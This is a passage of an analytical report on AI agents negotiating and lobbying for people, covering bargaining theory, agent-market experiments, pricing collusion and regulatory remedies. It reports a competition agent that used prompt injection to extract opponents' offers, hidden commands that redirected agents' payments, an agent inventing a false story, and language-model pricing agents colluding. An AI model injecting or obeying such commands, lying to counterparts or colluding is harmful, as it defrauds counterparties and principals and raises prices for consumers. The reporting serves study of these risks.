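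Stronger agents can hurt the people they represent. *Collective Hold-Up* (Iaryczower and Oliveros, 2022) models a buyer who needs agreements from several sellers and approaches them one at a time. If the buyer is willing to pay a lot, strengthening the sellers' bargaining position delays the deal and leaves them worse off. Sellers might therefore do better as a group if they all had weaker agents, even though each would want a stronger one.

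Buyers can hide their plans. Shahidi and colleagues mention that Disney bought land for Walt Disney World anonymously so that sellers wouldn't raise their prices. AI agents could make it cheap to buy in secret, though sellers' agents would presumably learn to look for this.

Krier's main answer is a self-assessed tax, often called a Harberger tax. Owners state their own price and regularly pay a percentage of it, so someone who claims $10 million to block a building would have to pay tax on that amount.

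Suppose a developer needs one owner's consent, and the project is worth anything from $0 to $100,000 to the developer, with every amount equally likely. The developer pays the owner's price if the project is worth more than that. An owner with a true minimum of v who faces a tax rate t does best to claim

(100,000 + v − 100,000t) / 2

| Owner's true minimum | Best claim without a tax | Best claim with a 30% tax |
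|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $70,000 | $55,000 |
| $70,000 | $85,000 | $70,000 |
| $90,000 | $95,000 | $80,000 |

The tax lowers all three claims, so more good projects can go ahead. But only the $70,000 owner claims the true value. An owner does so only if the tax rate equals the chance that the developer would pay that value, and this chance differs from owner to owner. The $90,000 owner now claims too little, pays $24,000 in tax, and may have to sell for $80,000.

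The tax can beat the voluntary rules because even owners who never wanted to sell have to pay it. It is also hard on people who value their homes highly but have little cash. AI could adjust the rate for each home by using verified facts to estimate the lowest price its owner would truly accept, but if those estimates were accurate enough, the developer could pay those prices and the tax would be unnecessary.

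Krier's other safeguard, making those who block a project compensate those who lose out, gives the second group a reason to exaggerate their losses. If homeowners must pay whatever loss the tenants report, the tenants' claims will also need a tax or an independent check.

### Who starts with the right?

All these bargains begin from rights the law has already assigned. Krier accepts that how those rights are assigned affects who ends up richer, and calls that assignment a constitutional choice. He would start with the rights courts have developed over centuries and let democratic politics revise them.

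Who holds the rights at the start can also change the outcome. Suppose a lorry firm would gain $2,000 a year by driving through the street where the child with asthma lives. The parents wouldn't accept less than $5,000 for the extra fumes, but they could afford to pay only $500 to prevent them. The lorries will stay away if the family has a right to clean air, but they will come if the firm has a right to use the street. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, so perfect bargaining would leave either one in place.

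Neither verification nor commitment can solve this, because nobody is lying or breaking a promise. Krier proposes public support so that poor people can afford good agents, but a good agent doesn't give the family $5,000 to bid with. He also wants everyone to have an equal vote on some community decisions, regardless of wealth. Someone would then have to decide which issues to settle by voting and which by trading, and wealthy groups would have a reason to lobby over that.

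Easier bargaining could make lobbying over rights more attractive. If the neighbours hold the right to clean air, the factory pays $33,000 for the filter. If the factory holds the right, the neighbours pay it $40,000, and it keeps $7,000 after buying the filter. Bargaining leads to equally clean air either way, but the right is worth $40,000 a year to the factory, so the two sides may still fight over who gets paid.

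Like Munger, Holcombe argues that only people with low transaction costs get to bargain over policy. If professional lobbyists were the first to have those costs lowered by AI, they could settle who starts with which rights before most households had an AI agent.

### Being paid not to do harm

If people will pay to avoid a harm, someone can profit by threatening it. Coase noticed this in his example of a rancher whose cattle eat a farmer's crops. A rancher who isn't liable for the damage might enlarge the herd so that the farmer will pay more to have it reduced. Making the rancher liable reverses the problem, because the farmer might then plant crops in the cattle's path to be paid not to grow them.

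Coase thought such manoeuvres happen only before an agreement and don't affect the long-run outcome. They may not affect the number of cattle, but his argument leaves out the cost of the manoeuvres themselves. A developer could have an AI system draw up plans for an ugly tower on every street in a city, intending to build none of them, and offer to withdraw each plan for $5,000. If each plan costs $200 to produce, the scheme is profitable even if only one street in twenty pays.

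Verification would help here, since a farmer pays only if he believes that the rancher would otherwise keep the larger herd. The residents' agents could ask for proof that the developer has financing and a builder, and ignore plans without it. Commitment could make things worse, because a developer could make an empty threat real by irrevocably instructing its agent to build unless the residents pay.

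### Rulers who can't bind themselves

Krier also discusses what the economist Daron Acemoglu calls the "political Coase theorem" problem. Private parties can rely on a court to enforce their contracts, but no higher authority can make a ruler keep one. Suppose a ruler earns $10 million a year from a monopoly that costs citizens $30 million. The citizens could pay the ruler $20 million a year to abolish it, and both sides would gain. But if they paid ten years in advance, the ruler could take the $200 million and restore the monopoly a month later.

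Krier answers that if agents record every price and payment publicly, a ruler can't hide the theft, and automated audits can spot corruption early. This would help where voters or courts can punish a ruler who breaks a promise, but much less where the ruler controls the courts, the police and perhaps the computers that run the agents.

Agents might do more by breaking large deals into small ones. If the citizens paid monthly, and only while the monopoly stayed abolished, the ruler would never have much to gain by cheating. Human negotiators can arrange this too, but agents could check compliance and collect small payments from millions of people at very little cost. The households that pay the gas utility $50 a year have the same protection, because they can stop paying if a later board drops the furnace rule. The utility would be more exposed if it relied on the households' promise to keep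 paying and spent heavily on new equipment.

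## What happens when AI agents negotiate for people

AI agents have made many thousands of deals in experiments, nearly all between one buyer and one seller. These deals were simpler than arranging for a million households to pay a gas utility, which no agent has yet done. The agents usually reach agreement, and the better agent often gets the better price. Very few of the experiments measured effects on anyone outside the deal.

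### A week of trading at Anthropic

In December 2025, 69 employees of Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for a week. Each volunteer got $100 to spend. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how Claude first interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's chat system without consulting anyone.

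Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel, with the same people and goods. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Only one of the four markets counted, and it was an all-Opus one. The volunteers didn't learn which it was until they had completed a survey about all four. In that market the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, for goods that included a snowboard and 19 ping-pong balls. People then met to hand over the goods.

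Most volunteers said they would do it again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. The agents still made mistakes that a faithful agent would avoid. One bought its user the same snowboard he already owned, which presumably hadn't come up in the short interview. Another invented a story about moving house while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog.

In the mixed markets, people represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. Anthropic also compared prices for the 161 items that sold in at least two of the four markets. For the same item, Opus on average earned $2.68 more than Haiku as the seller and paid $2.45 less as the buyer. Both differences were more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and for $38 when Haiku did.

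People represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, barely noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus had an average rating of 4.05 and deals by Haiku 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that could easily be due to chance. These people could compare their results side by side, which nobody can do in an ordinary market, so customers with poor agents may see little reason to switch.

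Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, which explained most of the gap. Aggressive buyers paid no less than others.

The price advantage moves money from one person to another. If a seller upgrades from Haiku to Opus, the price rises by $2.68. If the buyer then upgrades too, it falls by $2.45, which leaves it 23 cents above where it started. Each has a reason to pay for the upgrade, as the two heat-pump manufacturers did, but the upgrades nearly cancel out. The extra deals could be a real gain, unless Haiku would otherwise have closed them. The four markets closed 782 deals, an average of about 196, and the all-Opus market that counted closed 186, so better agents did not obviously increase the number of deals overall.

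Anthropic calls the experiment a pilot with a self-selected sample. The volunteers worked for the company that built the agents, traded with colleagues they would see again, and spent money their employer had given them. Strangers with more at stake might give their agents harsher instructions and would have more reason to cheat.

### How much does a better agent gain?

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models negotiate over real cars, electronics and properties. The models ranged from GPT-3.5, which was already old, to OpenAI's o3. The researchers told each buyer's agent to get the lowest price within a budget, and each seller's agent to make as much profit as possible without selling below cost.

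Zhu and colleagues used two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model, as their benchmark for an even match. The price was 9.5% lower on average when a weaker model sold to DeepSeek-R1, and about 2% higher when a weaker model bought from it. These are percentages of the price, and the seller's loss is larger as a share of profit. A dealer who pays $80 for something and sells it for $100 loses almost half the profit if the price falls by 9.5%.

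The averages come from only 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed. The average price was about $1.4 million, so expensive properties dominate the averages. For a buyer at that price, 2% is nearly $30,000.

Some agents also exceeded their users' budgets. The small model Qwen2.5-7B did so in 11.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 6.3%, and the stronger models in less than 3%. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* gives the example of a buyer who wanted to spend $500 on an iPhone and whose agent agreed to pay $900. Agents also bargained less hard when they had more to spend. Some revealed their budget to the seller, and a few then paid more than the list price.

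Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 supply contract negotiations using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Only the buyer knew how much demand to expect. The agents reached a deal 98.9% of the time and achieved 95.4% of the possible gains, before any cost of delay. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for mid-range models and none for the best.

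The agents were slow, though, taking about three rounds on average when the theoretical equilibrium needs 1.25. If each round makes a deal less valuable, this delay uses up 21% to 34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu treat that figure as a stress test, and for agents that answer within seconds the real loss would usually be much smaller.

Their results also suggest that the more capable agent doesn't always get the better deal. When models from the same company negotiated with each other, the buyer got 40% of the gains on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The best Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models. Project Deal compared two models from one company, which may be why the stronger one did so clearly better. A firm that chooses among several companies' models could pay for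 a more capable agent and get a worse deal.

Liang and Xu told the agents how heavily to weigh delay, and this setting accounted for 90% of the variation their design could explain in how the two sides split the gains. A firm can choose the setting freely, however much delay actually hurts it, much as it might send a negotiator who is less desperate for a deal. In Project Deal, by contrast, asking an agent to be tough made no clear difference. One possible reason for the contrast is that both agents in Liang and Xu's experiment knew each other's setting, while a Project Deal seller couldn't see the buyer's instructions.

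*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) warns that people with more resources could use better agents to dominate others. It mentions a proposal to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar capability. Liang and Xu's results suggest that this would not guarantee an even match, since equally capable models from different companies can get very different shares. The paper also points out that agents could reduce the power that online platforms already have over their users.

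### Friendliness and trickery

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) reports on a competition, led from MIT, to find out which instructions work best for negotiating agents. The instructions were written by 278 people from around the world. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model from 2024, so differences in performance came mostly from the instructions. The agents held 180,098 negotiations. In the final round, each of 197 agents faced every other agent in both roles, in exercises that included buying furniture, renting a home and agreeing terms of employment.

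Agents with warm, sympathetic instructions reached more deals than colder agents but got less from the deals they reached. Warmth helped most in negotiations over several issues, where each side can give way on what matters less to it. Dominant agents got more for themselves from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told only winning mattered. It did badly because other agents kept walking away.

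The scoring makes the results harder to apply to agents that faithfully serve their own principals. Agents earned credit for their own gains, for the other side's impression of them, and for finishing quickly. Someone selling a chair to a stranger may not care about the stranger's impression, so the winning agent may not be the best choice for that seller. The agents also never had repeat dealings that either side could remember, so a good reputation could not help them later.

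One agent, "Inject+Voss", relied on sending opponents a fake official instruction to list three offers, from an opening bid to a best and final one. It promised that it wouldn't see the answers, and many opponents complied. This trick is a form of *prompt injection*, which means hiding commands in text that another AI system will read. The agent was among the best at getting value for itself, but it ranked in the bottom 12% for how its opponents felt about the negotiation.

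An agent that gives away its secrets can't block a good deal by bluffing, so more deals might go through. But most of the gains would go to whoever was better at tricking the other side's agent into revealing its secrets.

The competition paper appeared in PNAS in 2026, but its agents ran on the 2024 model, and later models may be harder to fool. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, tested whether businesses could win over customers' agents with fake awards, invented reviews and hidden commands. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller models were much more vulnerable, and hidden commands often redirected all their payments to the dishonest business.

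### Too much choice

Magentic Marketplace is a simulated economy with up to 100 fictional customers and 300 fictional businesses, which are either restaurants or building contractors. Each customer's agent has instructions to find a business that meets all the customer's requirements at the lowest price, so the study tests faithful service quite directly, at least on the customers' side.

When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best matches, two models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when they had more options. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could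 see. These results count against the hope that agents will find good deals by searching far more widely than people do, although models with more time to reason might do better.

Every model also favoured the first proposal it received. Agents accepted it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third, which gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. If this bias persisted, a restaurant could gain more from answering a second sooner than from cooking better food. Restaurants would then compete to build faster software, which would not benefit customers. A customer could avoid this by telling the agent to collect five quotes before choosing, provided the agent followed the instruction.

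### When sellers' agents cooperate

Agents can also harm people outside a deal. Two petrol stations on the same road might each use software that sets prices to maximise its owner's profit. Suppose each station sells 50,000 litres a week. If they compete hard, each makes 5 cents a litre, or €2,500 a week. If both charge drivers 10 cents more and sell the same amount, each makes €7,500.

Competition usually protects drivers from high prices because a station can gain by undercutting its rival. By charging a cent less, it would win all the customers and make €14,000 a week, €6,500 more than before. But the rival can respond with low prices that cost the first station €5,000 a week. If the rival takes a week to notice the cut, it has to keep its prices low for just over nine days to make the undercutting unprofitable. If its software detects the cut within an hour, about 80 minutes of low prices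 are enough. Fast software therefore makes it easier to keep prices high, even if the stations never communicate.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed that simple pricing programs can learn to collude by themselves. In their simulations, each program learned by trial and error and sought only its own seller's profit. The programs never exchanged messages, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the other did too, and both then gradually returned to the high price.

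Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, found similar behaviour in agents that ran on GPT-4. Each agent had instructions to maximise its owner's long-run profit, and none had instructions to collude. The agents settled on lower prices when their instructions included a reminder that lower prices usually bring more sales.

The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that profit margins rose at stations that adopted the software and had local competitors, but not at adopters without competitors. In places with two stations, margins rose only if both had adopted it. If the software had simply helped each station understand its customers better, stations without competitors should have gained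 too. The researchers could not observe adoption directly, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how stations set prices. The software also predates language models.

Agents that are good at cooperating could make this worse. Human cartels often collapse because the members don't trust one another and cheat. Agents could monitor every price, forgive an accidental cut and prove to each other what they will do next. Two petrol stations could use the same method as the valley's ten firms, each submitting a program that charges the high price only if the other station's program is identical. They would then not need price wars, and drivers would pay €10,000 a week more. This would count as a success on a measure of how well the agents served and cooperated with the station owners.

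Drivers' agents could resist the high price if they cooperated too. If they pooled four weeks of purchases and offered them to the first station to cut its price by a cent, that station would make €56,000, compared with €30,000 from four weeks at the high price. Its rival couldn't win the customers back until the four weeks were over. But the drivers would have to organise first, and each would be tempted to let the others do it.

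### Drawing on a shared reserve

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that share a resource they can use up. Four copies of one model each managed a home's electricity. Each home fell 2.75 kilowatt-hours (kWh) short every night, or 11 kWh for all four, and could draw on a common reserve that partly refilled each day. The reserve refilled fastest when half full. Each agent's instructions were to keep its own home supplied for as long as the simulation lasted. The agents knew that heavy use could shrink the reserve for everybody, but they weren't told to protect it and couldn't talk to each other.

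The three models in the study were GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Grok-4.3. When the reserve could replace at least 11 kWh a day, all three kept it close to or above the level at which it refilled fastest. When it could replace at most 9.17 kWh, they effectively emptied it in 29 of 30 runs. The homes could have avoided this by switching off some appliances or by contributing more of their daytime solar power. Instead they kept up their supply early on, and at least 93% of the backup electricity they had to take from the grid came in the second half of the simulation.

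This resembles the valley, but the cause seems to be different. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated what four selfish households would do if they planned ahead. The reserve would last if each household gave every round 95% as much weight as the one before, so that supply ten rounds ahead counted about 60% as much as supply now. At 90%, supply ten rounds ahead would count about 35% as much, and the households would drain the reserve much as the AI agents did. The calculation is a rough guide because it considers only simple strategies and assumes that the households go on using the reserve indefinitely.

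Still, it suggests that the agents served their own principals badly. A home that wants power for as long as possible has a selfish reason to protect the reserve, and a more far-sighted agent would have done so. More competent agents might therefore improve the outcome here, although they make it worse in the valley. Telling the models to reason for longer helped Gemini a great deal but didn't help GPT or Grok. If the later shortages had fallen on a different neighbourhood, the four agents would have had no selfish reason to protect the reserve, even if they had been far-sighted.

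An earlier simulation, GovSim (2024), by Piatti and colleagues, also had language-model agents share renewable resources such as a lake full of fish. Each agent earned money from its own catch, and the agents could discuss what to do. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues note that most groups still failed to preserve the resource. The agents did better when Piatti and colleagues prompted them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also review other experiments in which stronger reasoning didn't reliably make agents more cooperative.

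### What the experiments measure

| Study | Each agent's instructions | Main outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trade according to one person's wishes and prices | Deals, prices, the traders' satisfaction |
| Zhu and colleagues | Get the best price within a limit | Discounts, profits, broken limits |
| Liang and Xu | Negotiate for one side's profit | Deals, total gains, how the two sides split them |
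| Vaccaro and colleagues | Follow a contestant's strategy in a given role | Deals, gains, the other side's impression, speed |
| Bansal and colleagues | Meet one customer's needs at the lowest price (customers' agents) | Customers' gains |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Keep one home supplied with electricity | State of the reserve, later shortages |

The negotiation studies count gains and losses only for the people in the deal, and Magentic Marketplace counts them only for customers. If a Project Deal agent had sold a drum kit, for example, the survey would have covered whether the buyer and seller thought the price was fair, but not whether the noise bothered the buyer's neighbours. The pricing and shared-resource studies look at wider harm, although in the energy simulation the only people harmed are those whose agents caused the damage.

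None of these experiments includes an official the agents can lobby, a vote that could change who holds which rights, or a single decision that a large group must agree on. Project Deal had 69 agents, but each deal needed only two of them to agree, and either could look for another partner. A developer who needs the consent of 100 homeowners can't replace one who refuses. A deal rate of 98.9% between one buyer and one seller is therefore weak evidence that agents could settle that kind of dispute or the dispute over the furnace rule.

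## Rules and agent designs that could change the outcome

If private deals can't settle a dispute like the one over the furnace rule, governments and AI companies could limit what agents do for their principals, provide agents for people who lack them, or change the procedures agents use. Most of these remedies also give someone a new reason to lobby.

### Duties to people other than the principal

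Lawyers already serve their clients within limits. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow in some form, a lawyer can't lie to a court and must point out a binding precedent that hurts the client if the other side hasn't. When only one side appears before a judge, its lawyer must disclose every important fact, even unfavourable ones, because nobody else is there to do so.

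A duty like that would help with diffuse interests. If the gas utility's agent knew that the furnace rule was worth $60 million a year to households, and nobody had told the board, the agent would have to disclose it without any household having to act. But the model rules don't impose this duty on lawyers who appear before an agency that is writing a rule. Those lawyers must be truthful, but they can omit unfavourable facts. Extending the duty to AI agents would also give the utility a reason to keep its agent ignorant by never asking it to estimate what households would gain.

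A narrower duty is to obey the law. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should refuse to act illegally even when doing so would benefit their principals. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the law of agency has always rested on the assumption that human agents must obey the law themselves, and that this duty stops principals from profiting by having someone else do the harm. An AI system doesn't risk prison for faking a tax return, as an accountant does, so its developers would have to build the refusal in.

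Law-following agents wouldn't sign letters with strangers' names. But they would make no difference in the case of an honest utility, or of the ten firms in the valley as long as their emissions are legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI, and that legislators didn't write existing laws with billions of agents in mind. For example, it is legal to book a table at every restaurant in town. Legislators would have to write new rules for such cases, and the principals would lobby over the wording.

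Krier combines several limits in nested layers. The law sets the outer boundary, so no agent may help with fraud. Each company that provides agents then sets its own terms and can refuse work that the law allows. Within those terms, the agent is the user's "tireless, personal advocate". A provider could add a duty to third parties to its terms without waiting for a legislature, but Krier expects users who find a provider's terms too restrictive to switch to a competitor.

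### Would users switch to a more loyal agent?

In the valley example, firms would leave a provider whose agents refuse to emit. Suppose all ten firms use such a provider, so each ends at 0. A firm that switches to a fully loyal agent can emit and get 2. The other nine have the same reason to switch, and if they all do, each firm ends at −7. If only one provider voluntarily adopts a duty not to emit, the firms therefore face the original problem again when they choose a provider.

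A law that covers every provider could prevent this if the fine for breaking it were large enough. If inspectors caught one emitting firm in four, the fine would have to be more than 8 to outweigh the gain of 2. Firms might run their own copies of an openly available model, and those would be harder to police than a handful of providers. Inspectors could then fine the firm for what its agent does, whoever built the agent.

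Krier thinks the cost of switching will approach zero. In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect the opposite for agents that big online platforms control. An assistant that has learned about its user for years gives much better service than a new one could, so users lose a lot by leaving it. That might keep them with a provider that imposes duties to third parties, but it would also keep them with one that exploits them.

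Users may even prefer a less loyal agent if the people it deals with can verify its limits. In the example of the professor who recommends students, a glowing letter for a strong student was worth only about 0.7 to the professor once AI made exaggeration easy. The employer would hire every student with a glowing letter if it knew that the professor's AI system refused to exaggerate, and each letter for a strong student would then be worth 9 (10 from the hiring, minus 1 for writing the letter). A utility with a sound case might likewise choose an agent that provably can't invent evidence.

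The employer can reward honesty because it reads the letters, but households can't reward the utility for reducing the pollution they breathe. Market pressure might therefore support a duty of honesty, but probably not a duty to take other people's losses into account, which would have to come from the law.

### Who decides what the duties are?

A developer that told its agents to weigh "the public interest" would be deciding for millions of users how much more they should pay for heating in exchange for cleaner air. A legislature's decision would be more legitimate, but the utility could lobby for a definition of the public interest that left furnaces out.

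An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute argues that any attempt to write laws, values or norms into AI systems once and for all will almost surely fail, because democratic norms keep changing. It proposes building agents with "normative competence", the ability to detect social sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust. These sanctions include criticism, refusals to do business and legal penalties. In the theory behind the proposal, ordinary people do most of the punishing, and an institution such as a court or legislature defines what counts as wrong so that they all punish the same things.

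Agents like these could adapt to a new rule much faster than a developer could retrain them. But they would learn only from harm that somebody notices and punishes. A household that never hears about the furnace rule won't criticise anyone for defeating it, and people living 80 years from now can't refuse to do business with a chemical company today.

### Agents for people who lack them

Kapoor and colleagues want "agent advocates", which act only for their users and run on users' own devices or on private servers. To make these agents possible, they propose public access to computing power and to AI models that platforms don't own, open technical standards, and competition rules that stop platforms from shutting the agents out.

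Agent advocates would make agents more faithful, but this report already assumes that agents are faithful. Kapoor and colleagues accept that advocates don't address collective action problems among agents, though they say advocates don't necessarily make these problems worse. They also hope that advocates could help organise users against platforms.

Krier would give people vouchers or computing credits to pay for agents, modeled on Sweden's school vouchers. The credits would be generous for democratic decisions, healthcare and education, but wouldn't cover disputes about parking. Krier also considers a general allowance that people could spend as they liked, which would spare officials from deciding which services are essential.

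The choice between a general allowance and a credit that is good only for public comments matters a lot for diffuse interests. Commenting on a tariff costs ten cents, and the commenter's expected benefit is a thousandth of a cent, so a faithful agent with a general allowance would spend it on something else. An agent with a comment credit would use it to comment, because the credit has no better use. But if a million households each used a ten-cent credit on the furnace rule, the public would pay $100,000 for a million comments, most of which would make the same point.

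A single advocate for all the households would avoid the repetition. California's Public Advocates Office does this for utility customers when the state regulator sets rates. Such an office can't free-ride, because arguing for customers is its job.

An advocate for the households still needs money to compete with the utility. In a Tullock contest with r = 1 and equal costs of effort, if the advocate spends $1 million, the utility does best to spend $5.3 million, and the households win 16% of the time. If the advocate spends $5 million, the utility spends $9.1 million, and the households win 35% of the time. The two sides then spend a combined $14.1 million for an expected gain of $7.1 million (35% of the rule's $20 million net benefit).

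At any budget up to $40 million, the spending in this model is twice the expected benefit. The model overstates the waste, because it counts all of the advocate's work as waste, even when that work gives the board useful evidence. But an advocate would do more good if the board's procedures made its decisions depend less on spending.

### Who instructs an advocate for people who can't speak?

Utility customers can complain if their advocate does badly. Future people can't, so someone else has to decide what their advocate should want.

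The chemical company could save $20 million by burying waste that will cost $1 billion to clean up in 80 years. An AI advocate for future people would have to weigh that saving against the later clean-up cost. If it discounted future costs by 3% a year, the clean-up would count as $94 million today, and the advocate would oppose the plan. At 6%, the clean-up would count as only $9.5 million, and the advocate would let the plan go ahead. Whoever sets the discount rate therefore effectively decides whether the company buries the waste, even if the advocate is faithful and competent.

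The company would therefore lobby over the rate. A legislature could make this harder by setting the rate in public, for all cases, before anyone knew which projects it would affect. The advocate would also need protection from the people it annoys. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the office lapse after one five-year term. Since 2016 Wales has had a similar commissioner, who advises public bodies but can't overrule them.

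### Checking who is filing

Identity checks are meant to prevent impersonation. The White House's *modernizing the regulatory comment process* (2024) says that regulations.gov used a reCAPTCHA test to help ensure that people submit the comments. The test can stop a simple script, but not a consultant's employee who pastes in AI-written letters under other people's names. Stronger checks, such as requiring an official ID, would prevent more impersonation, but they would also exclude people without the right documents and might deter a tenant who wants to criticise a landlord.

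The same document describes a tool that one agency used to reduce 300,000 comments to 30,000 distinct ones. Such a tool works much less well when a language model words every letter differently.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, addressed these problems in 2021 in *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*. Its advice to agencies includes that people should be able to disown comments filed in their names. A bill that the House Oversight Committee (2024) considered would have gone further by requiring labels on mass comments and requiring every agency to adopt a policy on computer-generated ones.

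ACUS is looking at the subject again. In April 2026 it advertised for a consultant to study how agencies process comments, aiming to produce a formal recommendation, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). On 26 October it asked the public for views, with a deadline of 28 December according to PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026), so new advice will take some time.

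### Fees and caps

A filing fee could replace the effort that AI has removed, and it wastes less. The ombudsman, for example, can read 400 of 1,000 claims. When filing took an evening worth $60, the office read the best 400, but claimants spent $24,000 worth of time. A $60 fee would select the same 400 claims and raise $24,000, which the office could return by paying $24 to each of the 1,000 people, whether or not they filed. The group would then gain the full $32,000, compared with $20,000 when filing is free and the office picks at random.

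That calculation treats $60 as equally important to everyone. For a claimant who has just lost a benefit, $60 may be a week's food, so the fee would keep out some of the people with the strongest claims. The office could refund the fee to anyone whose claim succeeds, but a poor claimant would still need the $60 up front.

A cap treats rich and poor more equally. If everyone could file two claims a year, people would save them for what matters most. ArXiv's limit on papers works this way. A cap hurts anyone who has many good claims, such as a tenant whose landlord keeps breaking the law. A firm could also get around a cap by filing through employees or subsidiaries, so caps depend on identity checks.

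Charging for public comments would do real damage because it would silence diffuse interests first. A household that stands to gain a thousandth of a cent from commenting won't pay even a dollar, while the utility would hardly notice a fee of $1,000.

### Weighing arguments instead of counting comments

American law already lets agencies ignore the number of comments. If they did, principals would have less reason to send so many. Suppose two manufacturers compete for the $30 million heat-pump rent, and the board's new procedures reduce r from 1 to 0.2. Their total spending falls from $15 million to $3 million. They might spend some of the savings on expert studies, but the board could at least learn something from those.

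Marcum and Paine, who both handled comments in federal jobs, warn that the few substantive comments on a controversial rule can get lost among the rest. They also find that a small number of proposals attract most of the comments, and that such proposals are becoming more common. An agency could therefore keep its ordinary procedures for most rules and prepare special ones for the few that attract many comments.

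Several agencies are using or testing AI for this work. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to analyse comments. It also reports a warning from former officials that courts could overturn rules made with AI's help. Newhouse (2026), in *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, reports a concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

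American courts expect agencies to respond to significant comments. An opponent could exploit this by filing thousands of pages of varied objections, hoping that the agency's AI system overlooks one good point, and then suing over it. A length limit or a rule that each party must list its main arguments on the first page would help.

### Random citizen panels

Instead of waiting for comments, the board could choose a panel of 25 households at random, pay them for a weekend, and have both sides present their cases. A household's comment has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of changing the result, but a panel member has one vote in 25, so even a selfish member's agent would advise them to listen carefully.

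Small panels can get the answer wrong by chance. If 60% of all households would support the rule after hearing the arguments, a panel of 25 has an 85% chance of supporting it, and a panel of 101 has a 98% chance. Ireland had 99 randomly chosen citizens consider its abortion law in 2016 and 2017, and in 2018 voters approved a change that the citizens had recommended.

A panel is easier to lobby than the public because the utility has to persuade only 25 people instead of a million households, and an AI system could prepare a separate message for each of them. Organisers could keep the members' names secret until the end, but they would still have to choose which experts the panel hears, and both sides would try to influence that choice. Panels cost too much to use for every rule, so they suit the few disputes where a large interest is spread across many people and no organisation represents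 them.

### Disclosure of automated lobbying

Once nearly everyone uses AI help, officials would learn very little from a rule that people must disclose it. The rule could also put households at a disadvantage if officials discounted letters from those that admit to using a chatbot, while the utility's lawyers polished their drafts by hand.

Requiring campaigns to disclose who paid for them would be more useful. In the South Coast case, it would have shown who funded the campaign, which reporters still can't determine. It would also make small hidden changes to a bill easier to spot, because a consumer group's agent could compare each change with the interests of whoever funded the people supporting it. Front groups could still hide their donors unless the rule covered the original source of the money.

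California has restricted undisclosed bots since 2019, but only when they try to sell something or influence an election, so a letter to a regulator falls outside the law. A newer state bill deals more broadly with AI in government. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) explains that state law generally lets any "person" comment on rules, request records or appear at hearings, and that AI has made it easier to take part. The state Senate passed the bill 38–0 before the committee's hearing on 23 June 2026. Laws of this kind must settle whether an agent that files without first asking its user still counts as that person.

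### Rules that a group enforces on itself

Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems whose users had managed them for generations without either private ownership or control from above. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed conditions that the successful ones tended to share:

- Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends.
- The rules suit local conditions.
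- Most of the people who must follow the rules can help change them.
- Monitors answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and grow with repeated violations.
- Users can settle disputes cheaply.
- The government lets the users organise themselves.
- In large systems, smaller groups sit within larger ones.

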